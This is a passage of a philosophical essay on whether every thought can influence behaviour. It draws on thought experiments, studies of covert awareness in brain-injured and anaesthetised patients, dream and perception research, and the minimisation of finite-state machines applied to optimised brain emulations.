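Another possible answer is that he is disposed to tell the secret but his resolve hides the disposition. Stout points out that a sugar cube inside cellophane is still soluble, although it won't dissolve if someone drops it in water. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, says that C. B. Martin decisively refuted the older view among philosophers that a thing's dispositions are what it would do in response to various stimuli. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses a common diagnosis, that in the problem cases something external interferes. A "fink" gives the object the disposition or takes it away just when the stimulus arrives, and a "mask" stops the disposition from showing.

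Unlike the cellophane around sugar, a resolve is part of the person. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject a similar answer in a debate about what it is to follow a rule. They argue that a person's own contrary dispositions can't be masking a straightforward disposition to follow the rule, because at least some of those contrary dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person. By the same reasoning, the secret-keeper has no hidden disposition to tell. Even if Handfield and Bird are wrong, the hidden disposition wouldn't protect an emulation. A programmer compares outputs, and a permanently masked disposition doesn't change them, just as a sugar cube in cellophane that nobody can remove won't dissolve any more than a glass one would.

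Hiding a secret from every possible questioner would also take an extraordinary amount of work. The man would have to work out exactly what he would have typed if he didn't know the secret, then type that, with the same pauses if timing counts. No human could do this reliably, but an engineer could arrange it for an emulation by running two copies, letting only one learn the secret, and connecting only the other to the terminal. If the programmers then optimised the whole system to preserve its outputs, they could delete the copy that knew the secret, along with everything else it was thinking.

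A defender could say of the silent copy, as of the paralysed patient, that someone with the same thoughts and a working terminal could report them. That is true, but connecting the terminal would change the system, and the programmers could still delete the copy even though such a change is possible. The reportability claim remains plausible for human secret-keepers, but it is false if it means that a thought with no influence on output is impossible even in principle.

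### A thought forgotten at once

Someone keeping a secret might still reveal it if asked later, but no one can reveal a thought that left no memory. Stout imagines an operation in which the anaesthetist uses only two drugs, one that paralyses and one that causes amnesia. Neither drug alone would remove the pain, so it is hard to see why the two together should. Stout suggests that a behaviourist can agree that the pain remains, because the patient would still scream if physically able to.

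Someone could do much the same to an emulation by disconnecting its outputs for an hour and then restoring a backup made before the hour began. Nothing the emulation did later could depend on what it thought during that hour. Its thoughts could still have affected its speech if the outputs had been connected, but a programmer who had to match only the actual outputs could skip simulating the hour.

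There would be plenty of time to ask someone about a thought that lasts an hour, but not about one that lasts a fifth of a second, because saying "What are you thinking?" takes about a second. The answer can still depend on the thought if the thought has left some trace. If every trace has gone by the end of the question, two copies of an emulation that differed only in this thought will be in the same state and will give the same answer.

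The defender can say that the person would have reported the thought if someone had already been asking the question when the thought began. But a person listening to a question, rather than looking out of a window, might not have had the same thought. A quicker input, such as a sudden noise, could perhaps interact with the thought and alter a blink, which would give the thought potential influence without making it reportable. So the reportability claim is false if people have thoughts that disappear this quickly and completely, and only evidence about people could establish whether they do.

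### The visualiser, the liar and the two screams

The 2017 post also describes a person who claims to visualise four-dimensional objects, and another who falsely claims the same skill but understands four-dimensional mathematics well. The author thinks an observer couldn't in general tell them apart. If someone asks how many corners a four-dimensional cube has, both will say 16. The visualiser may count them in the image, while the liar knows that the number doubles with each added dimension.

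The image causes the visualiser's answer and the calculation causes the liar's, so both thoughts affect behaviour and the example doesn't count against the reportability claim. A defender of the claim can add that other inputs would probably make the two people behave differently. They might take different amounts of time over hard questions or make different mistakes, and the liar might admit the lie for enough money. An optimised emulation of the visualiser, however, would have no lie to admit. It could calculate its answers while reproducing the original's pauses and claims to see the shapes.

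The two screaming rooms also involve two people. Both scream when someone presses a button, but one is suffering while the other is pretending and enjoys it. The author concludes that pressing the button has a different moral value in each room, although the reaction is the same. A critic argued that anyone who knew which person was suffering must have learned it from some difference in behaviour, perhaps in the past or through a third party. That isn't quite right, because something like Putnam's V-waves could provide evidence from inside the rooms.

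A better reply is that pressing the button is only one input. If someone asked the occupants whether to press it again, and promised to do as they said, the pretender would have a reason to say yes, so the pain could influence behaviour.

The author could strengthen the example by supposing that the pretender would behave like someone in pain for the rest of his life, whatever anyone did or offered. Stout, discussing aliens who imitate human beings, argues that a pretence needs some surrounding behaviour that is genuine and gives it a point, so a total pretence would just be a way of life. One can still insist that the man is enjoying himself, but that assumes what the example was supposed to prove, that someone's behaviour under every possible input doesn't determine what they experience.

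### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers cannot act at all. In Stout's retelling, they move about when young, then gradually take root and become still. They continue to have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, mostly about the weather, but are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behaviour, as this is ordinarily understood". One of them might hope for sun and feel disappointed when it rains, but the hope affects only what happens inside it.

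Strawson mainly argues against the theory that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that he instead ties desire to pleasure and displeasure. It adds that such creatures might include people with certain neurological injuries and imaginary beings born unable to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against the action-based theory but finds little argument for Strawson's own account.

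A functionalist can accept the Weather Watchers, since they perceive the weather and their mental states affect one another. Someone who holds the reportability claim will find them harder to accept. They can say of the paralysed patient that a person with the same thoughts and a working body could report those thoughts. That answer might also cover a Watcher who used to move, but it doesn't help with beings who never could move, because they have no working body to restore. An engineer who gave one of them a voice would have to decide what each inner state should make it say.

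Philosophers disagree about whether such beings are possible. According to Stout, Strawson accepts that his examples beg the question against behaviourists, but behaviourists still have to give a convincing account of the mind that rules the examples out. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and says that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". That definition doesn't mention behaviour, so anyone who accepts it will find the Weather Watchers coherent. Imagining oneself sitting still and watching the rain doesn't help to persuade anyone who rejects the definition, since a person sitting still could get up or answer a question.

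### Which cases count against the claim

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The thought lacks actual influence at most | The mute person; the person with ten seconds to live; the memory nobody asks about; both kinds of spartan, if something could change their minds; a human secret-keeper; the two screaming rooms, if the button is only one of many possible inputs |
| The thought lacks potential influence, or cannot be reported | The secret known only to a disconnected copy; a thought that vanishes with every trace before a question can reach it |
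| The case assumes what it is supposed to prove | The two screaming rooms, if they would match under every possible input; the Weather Watchers |
| The thought has influence, but something else could replace it | The visualiser and the liar |

The disconnected copy is a better counterexample than the Weather Watchers because the defender has to accept less for it to work. The defender already thinks that an emulation has thoughts when it is talking through a terminal. Unplugging the terminal changes nothing inside the program at that moment, so a defender who denies that the copy still has thoughts would have to say that the unplugging ended them.

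## Evidence from people whose thoughts go unreported

Brain injuries and anaesthetic drugs can stop people from reporting their thoughts, much as unplugging its terminal would stop an emulated brain. Some patients understand what others say to them but can't move, and some respond during an operation but remember nothing afterwards. Healthy people also have many thoughts they never mention, and they may see more in a glance than they have time to describe. Researchers have found ways to learn about some of these unreported thoughts.

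### Patients who understand but cannot move

In 2005 a traffic accident left a 23-year-old woman with a severe brain injury. Five months later she slept and woke but responded to nothing anyone said, and doctors diagnosed a vegetative state. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, scanned her with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity rose in a region involved in planning movements when they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and in regions that people use to find their way around when they asked her to imagine walking through her home. They couldn't distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers.

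Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might trigger the activity automatically. Owen's group replied that the activity continued for half a minute, until they told her to rest. The brain's usual response to hearing a word is far shorter.

The same group later found a patient who could use the two images to answer questions. He had given no intelligible response in the five years since a traffic accident, according to Discover's *Scans unlock hidden life in vegetative brains*. The researchers asked him simple questions, such as whether he had a brother, and told him to imagine walking around his house for yes and playing tennis for no. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) report that he answered five of six questions correctly and that the scanner picked up almost nothing for the sixth. They had tested 54 patients, and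 five could change their brain activity on request.

The largest study so far is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), by Yelena Bodien and colleagues. Six centres tested 353 patients with functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60, or 25%, responded with brain activity. But the tests detected a response in only 43 of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. Since the tests missed most of the patients known to understand, they probably also miss many who understand but show no visible response.

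The tests can also give a positive result when there is no command-following to detect. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods of analysing EEG and applied them to recordings made when nobody had given a command. In a first set of 974 hospital patients, three of the methods gave positive results for 13.8%, 22.2% and 23.3% of the patients whose recordings were long enough. The rates were similar in 730 new patients. The same methods gave positive results for 11.5% to 27.3% of people who had been comatose for a day after cardiac arrest.

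This doesn't show that the patients in the original studies were unaware. Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt the methods mostly from published descriptions, and second rebuilds of two methods gave results that disagreed with the first. A patient who hears a command and can't follow it may also differ from one who hears no command. The other seven methods did much better. One comes from Jan Claassen and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that about 15% of their unresponsive patients with recent brain injuries followed commands covertly. Their method gave false positives for 6.9% of the first set of patients and 3.4% of the second, so false positives could account for some of Claassen's cases but probably not all.

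Some patients may not need a brain scanner to show that they can respond to commands. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes patients whose faces move in response to commands, but too slightly for clinicians to see. Their thoughts were already affecting their behaviour, but nobody was measuring it finely enough. The paper also points out that a patient can fail to follow a command because of a fault at any step between hearing and moving. A lack of response therefore doesn't show whether the patient lacks the thought or only the means of expressing it.

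The man who answered questions is a real counterpart of Cohen and Dennett's paralysed patient. His thoughts affected neither speech nor movement, but the researchers gave him another way to report them, through a scanner. He understood the question, remembered whether he had a brother, and chose the image that stood for his answer, much as he would once have chosen a word. The scanner worked because his ability to report was still intact. A display connected to the sorting program's tally, by contrast, would show the tally whatever anyone asked.

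That is good evidence that his thoughts had the kind of potential influence that matters to defenders of the reportability claim, who can say that he lacked only a working body. But it is evidence only about the thoughts he could convey by answering yes or no, and a patient might have others that never become available for an answer.

### Responses that nobody remembers

Stout's imagined anaesthetist used one drug to paralyse the patient and another to cause amnesia. Real operations often combine a paralysing drug with anaesthetics that impair memory, so a patient could be awake for part of an operation without anyone finding out. *General Anesthesia* explains that asking patients after they recover misses any experience that left no explicit memory, and describes a way of asking during the operation, called the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist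 inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm, which keeps the drug out of the forearm so that the hand can still move. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze.

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), researchers at six sites tried the isolated forearm technique on 260 adults just after inserting a breathing tube. Twelve patients (4.6%) squeezed a hand on command, and five of them squeezed again to indicate pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

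Younger patients seem to respond more often. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) report that 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 (11%) responded to commands. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nearly half of them also signalled pain, and nobody remembered the commands, although one participant clearly remembered the surgery.

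A hand might close by reflex at the sound of a voice, so Lennertz and colleagues also read out nonsense statements. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. So some patients probably understood the command, but the result is only just significant, and a few squeezes may have been meaningless.

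Older studies found much higher rates. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. These studies were generally of low quality, and many used light anaesthesia, often for caesarean sections. In one from 1993, 29 of 30 women responded and none remembered it. Across the studies that asked about memory, only 30 of 485 patients remembered anything.

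Anaesthetists disagree about how much awareness a squeeze implies. The patient could be fully awake, or in a state between waking and unconsciousness in which a person can obey a simple order and do little else. Brain monitors haven't resolved the disagreement. *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* reports that some measures designed not to rely on behaviour failed to identify the patients who could respond. Linassi and colleagues mention an experiment in which awake volunteers received only a paralysing drug. Their readings on a widely used monitor could drop below 50, and anaesthetists aim for 40 to 60 during surgery.

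When a patient wearing the cuff feels pain, the pain influences output at once, because the patient's hand squeezes. Most patients don't wear a cuff. Without one, a patient in the same state can't squeeze, forgets the pain within the hour and never mentions it, so the pain may never influence anything they say or deliberately do. This is about as close as medicine comes to a thought without actual influence. The reason to believe the pain still has potential influence is that patients in the same state squeeze when they are wearing a cuff.

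Unreported experiences may still produce signs in the body. In the 2017 study, half of the patients who responded showed signs of a stress reaction, compared with 2.4% of the others. But tissue damage can cause such a reaction in someone who feels nothing, so a programmer might be able to reproduce the reaction without reproducing the pain.

People also forget most of what they experience during sleep. Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012) describe dreaming as consciousness disconnected from the environment and argue that this state is common under anaesthesia too. To study experience during sleep, researchers wake people repeatedly and ask what was going through their minds. In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Francesca Siclari and colleagues (2013) woke seven people a total of 778 times over 44 nights. The sleepers described a specific experience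 after 77% of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams, and after 34% of awakenings from other stages.

Siclari and colleagues counted white dreams separately. These are reports in which a sleeper is sure of having experienced something but can't say what. The obvious explanation is that the sleeper forgot the content of an ordinary dream on waking. In *White dreams are made of colours*, Peter Fazekas and colleagues (2019) suggest instead that at least some white dreams were faint or indistinct experiences to begin with, so there was little content to forget.

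Brain recordings might help to decide between these explanations. In 2017 Siclari's group found that slow waves at the back of the brain were weaker before people woke from white dreams, or from dreams they could describe, than before they woke with no experience to report. This suggests that white dreams are real experiences and not just a feeling people have on waking. However, William Wong and colleagues (2020), in *The Dream Catcher experiment*, analysed recordings without knowing which came before a dream report and didn't find the expected differences between dreaming and dreamless sleep.

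If forgetting explains white dreams, they affect the sleeper's report only slightly. A dream about a flooded school and one about a missed train would both lead to "I was dreaming, but I don't know what about". An optimiser that had to preserve only what the sleeper says on waking could replace one dream with the other, or with anything else that produced the same sentence.

That would not be enough if someone could question the sleeper during the dream, which is sometimes possible. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021), Karen Konkoly and colleagues asked simple sums and other questions of people who knew they were dreaming. The dreamers answered by moving their eyes or twitching facial muscles. They answered correctly in 18.4% of 158 attempts and usually didn't answer at all. As with the forearm technique, the question has to come at the right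 time.

### Thoughts sampled with a beeper

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades collecting thoughts that people would otherwise never have mentioned. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random while they go about their day. Usually about six times a day, they write down whatever they were experiencing in the last instant before the beep. The investigators interview them about the samples within 24 hours, and participants repeat the process on several other days.

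One participant was looking at her little toe and silently saying, "My pinky toe is ugly." Another, who had just noticed a restaurant while driving, was saying "Thai food!" to herself in an enthusiastic tone. Without the beeper that prompted these reports, probably nobody else would have known about the first thought. Random sampling also partly answers the objection that people asked for examples of their thoughts will choose the ones easiest to report, since the participants don't choose the moment.

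The method can still capture only what participants can report after the beep. A thought that vanished before they could report it, leaving no trace, would never enter the data. If half of someone's thoughts were like this, their reports would be the same as if none were.

The more familiar objection is that the probe changes what it measures. Hurlburt and colleagues quote William James, who compared introspection to turning up the gas quickly enough to see how the darkness looks. They also quote John Stuart Mill's answer, that we can study a mental act through memory the moment after it happens. The beeper method uses this approach. Hurlburt and colleagues concede that even the moment before the beep is somewhat disturbed, since participants know they are carrying a beeper, but argue that no known method of introspection disturbs it less.

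The interviews may also shape what participants report. On the first day, a typical participant first claims she was "saying" something to herself, then changes this to "thinking" it, and finally admits that she doesn't know how the thought was present to her. Hurlburt takes this to show that people need training to describe their experience accurately. A sceptic could say that the training teaches them to give the kind of description the interviewer accepts. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who debated the method with Hurlburt in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), doubts that people are reliable about even basic features of their current experience. Hurlburt and colleagues say that readers will have to judge for themselves whether the investigators are trustworthy, but this doesn't provide an independent check.

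A brain-imaging study gives some outside evidence. In *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, Hurlburt and colleagues (2016) scanned five people while they silently repeated words on request. After training the same people with the beeper, they scanned them again and sampled their spontaneous thoughts. Inner speech on request lowered activity in a region that processes sound, while spontaneous inner speech raised it. The sample is very small, but the difference suggests that thoughts produced on request can be unlike spontaneous ones. It also suggests that the beeper reports carry some real information about what was happening before the beep, because scans grouped by those reports differed.

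Even inexact reports can support the reportability claim. A participant's thought about her toe influenced her answer even if she is wrong about whether she said the words silently or merely thought them. But if people can't reliably tell the two apart, a rewrite could turn one into the other without changing any report.

### Seeing more than one can say

Everything so far concerns thoughts that someone could report one at a time. A visual scene contains many things at once, and people often feel they see all of it in detail, even though they can describe only a little before it changes. The philosophical dispute about this depends heavily on a 1960 experiment.

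George Sperling, in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, showed people rows of letters for a twentieth of a second. When they tried to report the whole display, they managed four or five letters however many there were. In another condition, the display had three rows of four characters, and a high, medium or low tone sounded just after it vanished to indicate which row to report. People reported about three of the four characters in that row. Since they couldn't know in advance which row the tone would select, they must have had about three quarters of every row available, or roughly nine of the twelve characters. When the tone came a second after the display vanished, this advantage had almost disappeared.

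Participants in such experiments commonly say they saw all or nearly all of the letters. Block accepts these reports in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011). The results with the tone show that detailed information about most of the letters persisted briefly. Working memory, which holds what a person can use for reasoning and report, can hold only about four letters. So if people consciously saw most of the letters in detail, their experience contained more than they could access. This view is known as overflow.

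The usual reply is that people experience only a gist, such as "three rows of letters", and a few letters in detail, while the rest is stored unconsciously until the tone makes some of it conscious. Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues tested this in *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations* (2009) by putting a few rotated or mirror-reversed letters into the rows that participants didn't have to report. Participants often believed they had seen only ordinary letters. If they had experienced each shape in detail, we would expect them to have noticed more of the false letters.

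A defender of overflow can say that participants experienced the odd shapes but misjudged them because they expected letters. It is hard to see how further questions could settle whether participants had a detailed experience and described it wrongly, or had a vague one and described it correctly. Phillips has added a third possibility, that the tone affects how people experience the display itself, since perception takes time and events shortly after the stimulus can influence it.

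Researchers have since looked for signs of experience outside the reported row. Zohar Bronfman and colleagues (2014), in *We See More Than We Can Report*, coloured the letters and found that people could judge how varied the colours were in rows they weren't reporting, without reporting the letters any less accurately. Emily Ward and colleagues replied in 2016 that someone can judge the overall variety of colours without experiencing each colour. That reply seems right, and there is direct evidence that people overestimate how much colour they see. Michael Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, let people look around scenes in virtual reality while gradually removing colour from everything except the area they were looking at. In the most extreme condition, nearly a third of participants didn't notice that less than 5% of the display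 was in colour.

Sperling's experiment doesn't refute the reportability claim, whichever side is right. Any one of the twelve letters could have influenced the report, because the tone could have selected its row, but people couldn't report all twelve on the same occasion. Until the tone sounds, an optimised emulation would have to keep enough information to report any row, so a programmer couldn't delete the letters that nobody was going to ask about. But the programmer could store them in whatever form was most efficient. If Block is right, the original experienced about nine letters in detail before the tone, and a program that kept them in an unconscious store would lose part of that experience while answering every question just as well. If the gist view is right, the original kept most of the letters in an unconscious store too.

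Two more recent studies come closer to testing whether people can experience something without accessing it at the time. In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 40 people each. They played people a background noise that they didn't notice while it was playing, and later asked about its qualities. Most of us know the effect from a refrigerator that we hear only when it stops. The participants could judge the sound accurately, and the second experiment suggested that neither unconscious processing nor a reaction to the noise stopping fully explained this.

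Makaela Nartker and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, studied people who fail to notice an unexpected object because they are concentrating on something else. Across five experiments with about 25,000 participants, those who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance when they had to guess the object's location, colour or shape. They were also generally reluctant to say they had noticed something. Many may have had a faint experience of the object and answered no because they weren't sure.

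Both results should make a programmer cautious about relying on a single question, because one who checked an optimised emulation by asking only "Did you notice anything?" could remove a great deal that a second question would have revealed. For the same reason, the results support the defender of the reportability claim, who needs only one question that would elicit a report. They don't settle the argument about overflow, because a correct guess could come from unconscious information, and the noise may have been available all along to anyone who attended to it.

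### Tracking experience without asking

Asking people about their experience might change it, so some experiments avoid asking. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image and the person's perception switches between them every few seconds. When the images move in different directions, the eyes follow whichever one the person perceives, so experimenters can track perception with a camera. Researchers call these no-report experiments, but they still rely on output, since the perception influences eye movements even when the person says nothing.

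Researchers have mainly used these experiments to find out whether the front of the brain contributes to experience itself or only to thinking about it and reporting it. In *Binocular Rivalry*, Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) used eye movements and pupil size to detect when the image people saw switched. Frontal areas were active when people pressed buttons to report each switch, and much less active when they only watched. Activity at the back of the brain differed less between the two conditions. But Vishal Kapoor and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in the frontal cortex of macaque monkeys that were not reporting what they saw, and could still tell from the recordings which image the animal was seeing.

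In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), Block objects that people can still think about what they see when they aren't asked to report it. Someone lying in a scanner with nothing else to do may well think "now it's the red one" at every switch. A bored monkey might do something similar. Activity in the frontal cortex could then come from these unrequested thoughts, even if the experience itself depends only on the back of the brain.

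Block's solution is to use switches in perception that give people nothing to think about. Jan Brascamp and colleagues (2015), in *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, showed each eye a different pattern of moving dots. The patterns were so alike that people couldn't tell when their perception switched from one to the other, although separate tests confirmed that it did. The frontal response that normally accompanies a switch almost vanished.

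Phillips and Jorge Morales (2020), in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, question this apparent example of experience that nobody can report. They ask why anyone should think the experience changed if the person can't notice any difference. The brain may have switched from one eye's signal to the other's while the experience stayed much the same. Block replied, but the more thoroughly an experiment prevents people from noticing a change, the weaker the evidence that their experience changed.

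The largest recent test hasn't resolved this. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate Consortium had supporters of two rival theories agree on predictions in advance. One theory gives the frontal cortex a central role, and the other locates consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for up to 1.5 seconds. All the pictures were plainly visible, but participants were asked to press a button only for certain targets.

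Neither theory did well. The frontal cortex carried some information about what people were seeing, but less than one theory's supporters expected, and it mostly failed to show the predicted burst of activity when a picture disappeared. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the picture, but without the sustained synchronisation that the other theory predicted. Block's objection applies here too, since a second and a half is plenty of time to think about a picture, whether or not people have to press a button. As of 2025, researchers could show that people's brains registered visible things they were never asked about, but still couldn't separate experiencing those things from briefly thinking about them.

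### Why no experiment on people could produce the counterexample

Suppose a research team claimed to have found a conscious thought that had only internal effects. The team would need evidence that a particular person had this thought at a particular time. If that evidence were anything the person said or did, then or later, the thought would have influenced their behaviour and the claim would be false.

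The evidence could instead come from a brain scanner, and the person might never show the thought in any other way. If output includes whatever an observer can record, the scan is an output and the announcement is false again. If output means only speech and movement, the team must still justify interpreting this pattern of activity as a conscious thought, which it can do only by comparison with people who had the same pattern and reported something. It must also show that no question, noise, threat or bribe would have made this person reveal the thought. It could try only one of these at that moment, because the first would change the person's state before the second arrived.

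Researchers usually get around this by repeating an experiment and averaging the results, as Sperling did by cueing different rows on different trials. That works for kinds of experience that recur, but not for a single passing thought, which may never occur again in a brain in exactly the same condition.

The same limitation weakens the evidence for the reportability claim. The patients who covertly followed commands, the patients with cuffs and the people with beepers all support the claim because someone found a channel or a question that let them report their thoughts. Patients who fail every test don't count against it, because nobody can tell whether they are thinking anything. So the studies show that many thoughts that seemed to have no influence could have had some, but they can't establish what proportion of thoughts this is true of.

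An emulation would be much easier to test than a person. Its operators could save its state in the middle of a thought, start a thousand copies from that state, and give each copy a different question. They could then give the same questions to copies started from an edited state without the thought, and compare the answers. They still couldn't try every possible question, but they would have the program itself, and for some kinds of program it is possible to prove, without trying every input, that two states will never lead to different outputs.

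## What can be merged without changing any output

Computer scientists can give such a proof for a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed number of possible states. At each step the machine receives an input, produces an output (possibly blank) and moves to its next state. In the type called a Mealy machine, the output and the next state depend only on the current state and the input. Any program running on a computer with limited memory is a machine of this type, because the memory can hold only so many patterns. An emulation would therefore be an enormous finite-state machine.

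Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022) note in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* that machines with fewer states make smaller circuits, so engineers have long studied how to reduce them. To decide whether a machine needs a particular state, they check whether any input could produce different outputs from that state than from another. The reportability claim raises the same question about thoughts.

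### When two states can merge

Suppose a machine starts in state s and receives a sequence of inputs w. Write λ(s, w) for the sequence of outputs it produces. Two states s and t are equivalent, or s ≡ t in symbols, if

λ(s, w) = λ(t, w) for every possible sequence of inputs w.

A programmer can merge two states, s and t, without changing any output exactly when they are equivalent, meaning that every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. If some input sequence produces different outputs from s and t, the merged state would give the wrong output in one of the two cases. If none does, the programmer can send the machine to t whenever it would have gone to s, and its outputs will stay the same.

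*Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) describes this in terms of a state's past and future, for machines that only accept or reject a sequence of inputs. A state's past is the set of sequences that lead to it, and its future is the set of sequences that the machine accepts if it starts there. Minimisation merges all states that have the same future, even if their pasts differ, so it discards any difference in the machine's history that can't affect its later outputs.

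Nobody could test every w, since there are infinitely many. A procedure that Edward Moore published in 1956 makes this unnecessary. For machines with outputs of any kind, it goes like this:

1. Put two states in the same group if they give the same output for every single input.
2. Within each group, check where each input leads. If some input leads two states of the group into different groups, separate those two states.
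3. Repeat step 2 until a round splits no group.
4. Build a new machine with one state for each remaining group.

The groups in step 1 contain states that no single input can separate. After one round of splitting, each group contains states that no sequence of two inputs can separate; after two rounds, no sequence of three, and so on. If a round splits nothing, the next round starts with the same groups, so no later round will split anything either. The states still grouped together are then equivalent.

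Berstel and colleagues add that the smallest machine is unique, apart from the names of its states. A programmer who must preserve the output for every input therefore has no choice about which distinctions to keep.

### A mind with two tunes

An example is a very simple mind that can have tune A, tune B or nothing in its head. It has four states: I (idle), A (thinking of tune A), A* (thinking of tune A, with a trace of having just thought of B) and B (thinking of tune B). The mind can hear either tune, time can pass, or someone can ask what it is thinking. Only the question produces an output.

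| State | a (hears tune A) | b (hears tune B) | tick (time passes) | ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | B | I | answers "nothing", goes to I |
| A | A | B | A | answers "tune A", goes to I |
| A* | A* | B | A* | answers "tune A", goes to I |
| B | A* | B | B | answers "tune B", goes to I |

Step 1 of Moore's procedure gives three groups, {I}, {A, A*} and {B}, because the question gets a different answer in each. Only {A, A*} could split further. Inputs a and tick leave A and A* where they are, in the same group. Input b leads from both to B, and ask leads from both to I. The group therefore doesn't split, so A and A* merge and the smallest machine has three states.

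The trace in A* has internal influence only. It persists while time passes or tune A plays again, so it changes the machine's later states. But the next b or ask removes it, and no output ever depends on it. If the trace is just a leftover in memory, losing it doesn't matter. But if it makes tune A sound sweeter after tune B, merging the two states removes a difference in experience that this mind could never have mentioned.

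The result would change if the machine could also respond to "What were you thinking before that?", answering "tune B" from A* but "nothing" from A. Step 1 would then separate A from A*, and the machine would need all four states. People can usually answer follow-up questions like this, which is why the reportability claim is plausible for them. But the question separates the two states only if the original machine could already answer it.

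In these terms, the reportability claim is that no mind has two equivalent states that differ in a thought, as A and A* do. A mind could still have equivalent states that don't differ in any thought. For example, an emulation might store the same memory at either of two addresses, depending on which was free.

Optimising an emulation could also make the claim true of it. In any minimised machine, every two states produce different outputs for some input. The three-state mind has no pair like A and A* because the programmer has removed it. So even if testers confirmed that an optimised emulation could report every thought it had, the original might have had thoughts it could not report, and the optimisation might have deleted them.

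### All inputs and expected inputs

If nobody will ever ask the four-state mind anything, its outputs are always blank. All four states are then equivalent, and the smallest machine has one state and does nothing. States that may be merged under a guarantee covering all inputs may also be merged under one covering only the expected inputs. The reverse is false, because the memory nobody asks about may be merged away only under the second guarantee.

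A less drastic restriction is that people ask only if a tune has played since the last question. The mind is then never idle when a question arrives, so the programmer doesn't have to preserve the answer "nothing". They can merge I with A and A*, or with B, but not both, because A and B need different answers. Either choice leaves two states and gives the right answer to every question that people will ask.

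Larrauri and Bloem (2021), in *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines*, call two states compatible if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs that the specification covers for both. They point out that a state can be compatible with each of two others that are not compatible with each other, as I is with A and B here. Two programmers who guarantee the same outputs only for expected inputs could therefore start with the same emulation and remove different distinctions. A merge that keeps this guarantee can add a thought as well as delete one. If one programmer merged I into A and ran the merged state the way the original ran A, the mind would have a tune in its head whenever it used to have nothing.

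Renkin and colleagues give an example in which seven states reduce to three. Two of the seven can go into any of the three groups, because they lead only to themselves and any output is acceptable from them. In an emulation, the corresponding states would be ones whose answers nobody will ever check. Finding the smallest machine is also harder when the specification leaves some outputs open. Renkin and colleagues explain that the problem is then NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This does little to protect an emulation, since an optimiser doesn't have to find the smallest program. Renkin and colleagues propose a faster method that finds a small enough machine, though not necessarily the smallest.

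A limit on the length of a life has a similar effect to a limit on questions. Suppose the mind takes two steps to answer, so that the question first puts it into a state of being about to answer, and it answers at the next step. None of the original four states now produces an output after a single input, so step 1 of the procedure puts all four in the same group. The next round separates I and B from A and A*, because the question leads to different answers. If the mind has two steps left, the programmer must keep A apart from B, but if it has only one, all four states can merge. The same reasoning applies to the person with ten seconds to live.

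*On the Hopcroft's minimization algorithm* (2007) discusses cover automata, which must agree with the original machine on every input sequence up to a maximum length but can do anything with longer ones. If operators decided in advance to run an emulation for exactly a year, they could ask for a program that would pass every possible test lasting up to a year. This would protect thoughts late in the year less than early ones, because fewer questions could be asked after them.

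The inputs that matter also depend on where the programmer draws the boundary. Larrauri and Bloem study a system in which one machine, the head, sends signals to another, the tail. Two tails that behave differently on their own can be interchangeable behind a particular head, because that head never sends the signals that would reveal the difference. Similarly, a small network that a computer swaps into an emulation might respond wrongly only to signals that the rest of the emulated brain can't send. Those errors could appear if someone upgraded the rest of the brain and it began to send those signals.

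### When more than one answer will do

A customer may not ask for exactly the same output, since people don't always give the same answer to a question. If asked what they are thinking, a hungry person might say "lunch" or "nothing much", and a person worrying about work might say "work" or "nothing much". If the emulation only has to say something the person could have said, a programmer can merge these two states and make it answer "nothing much" in both cases.

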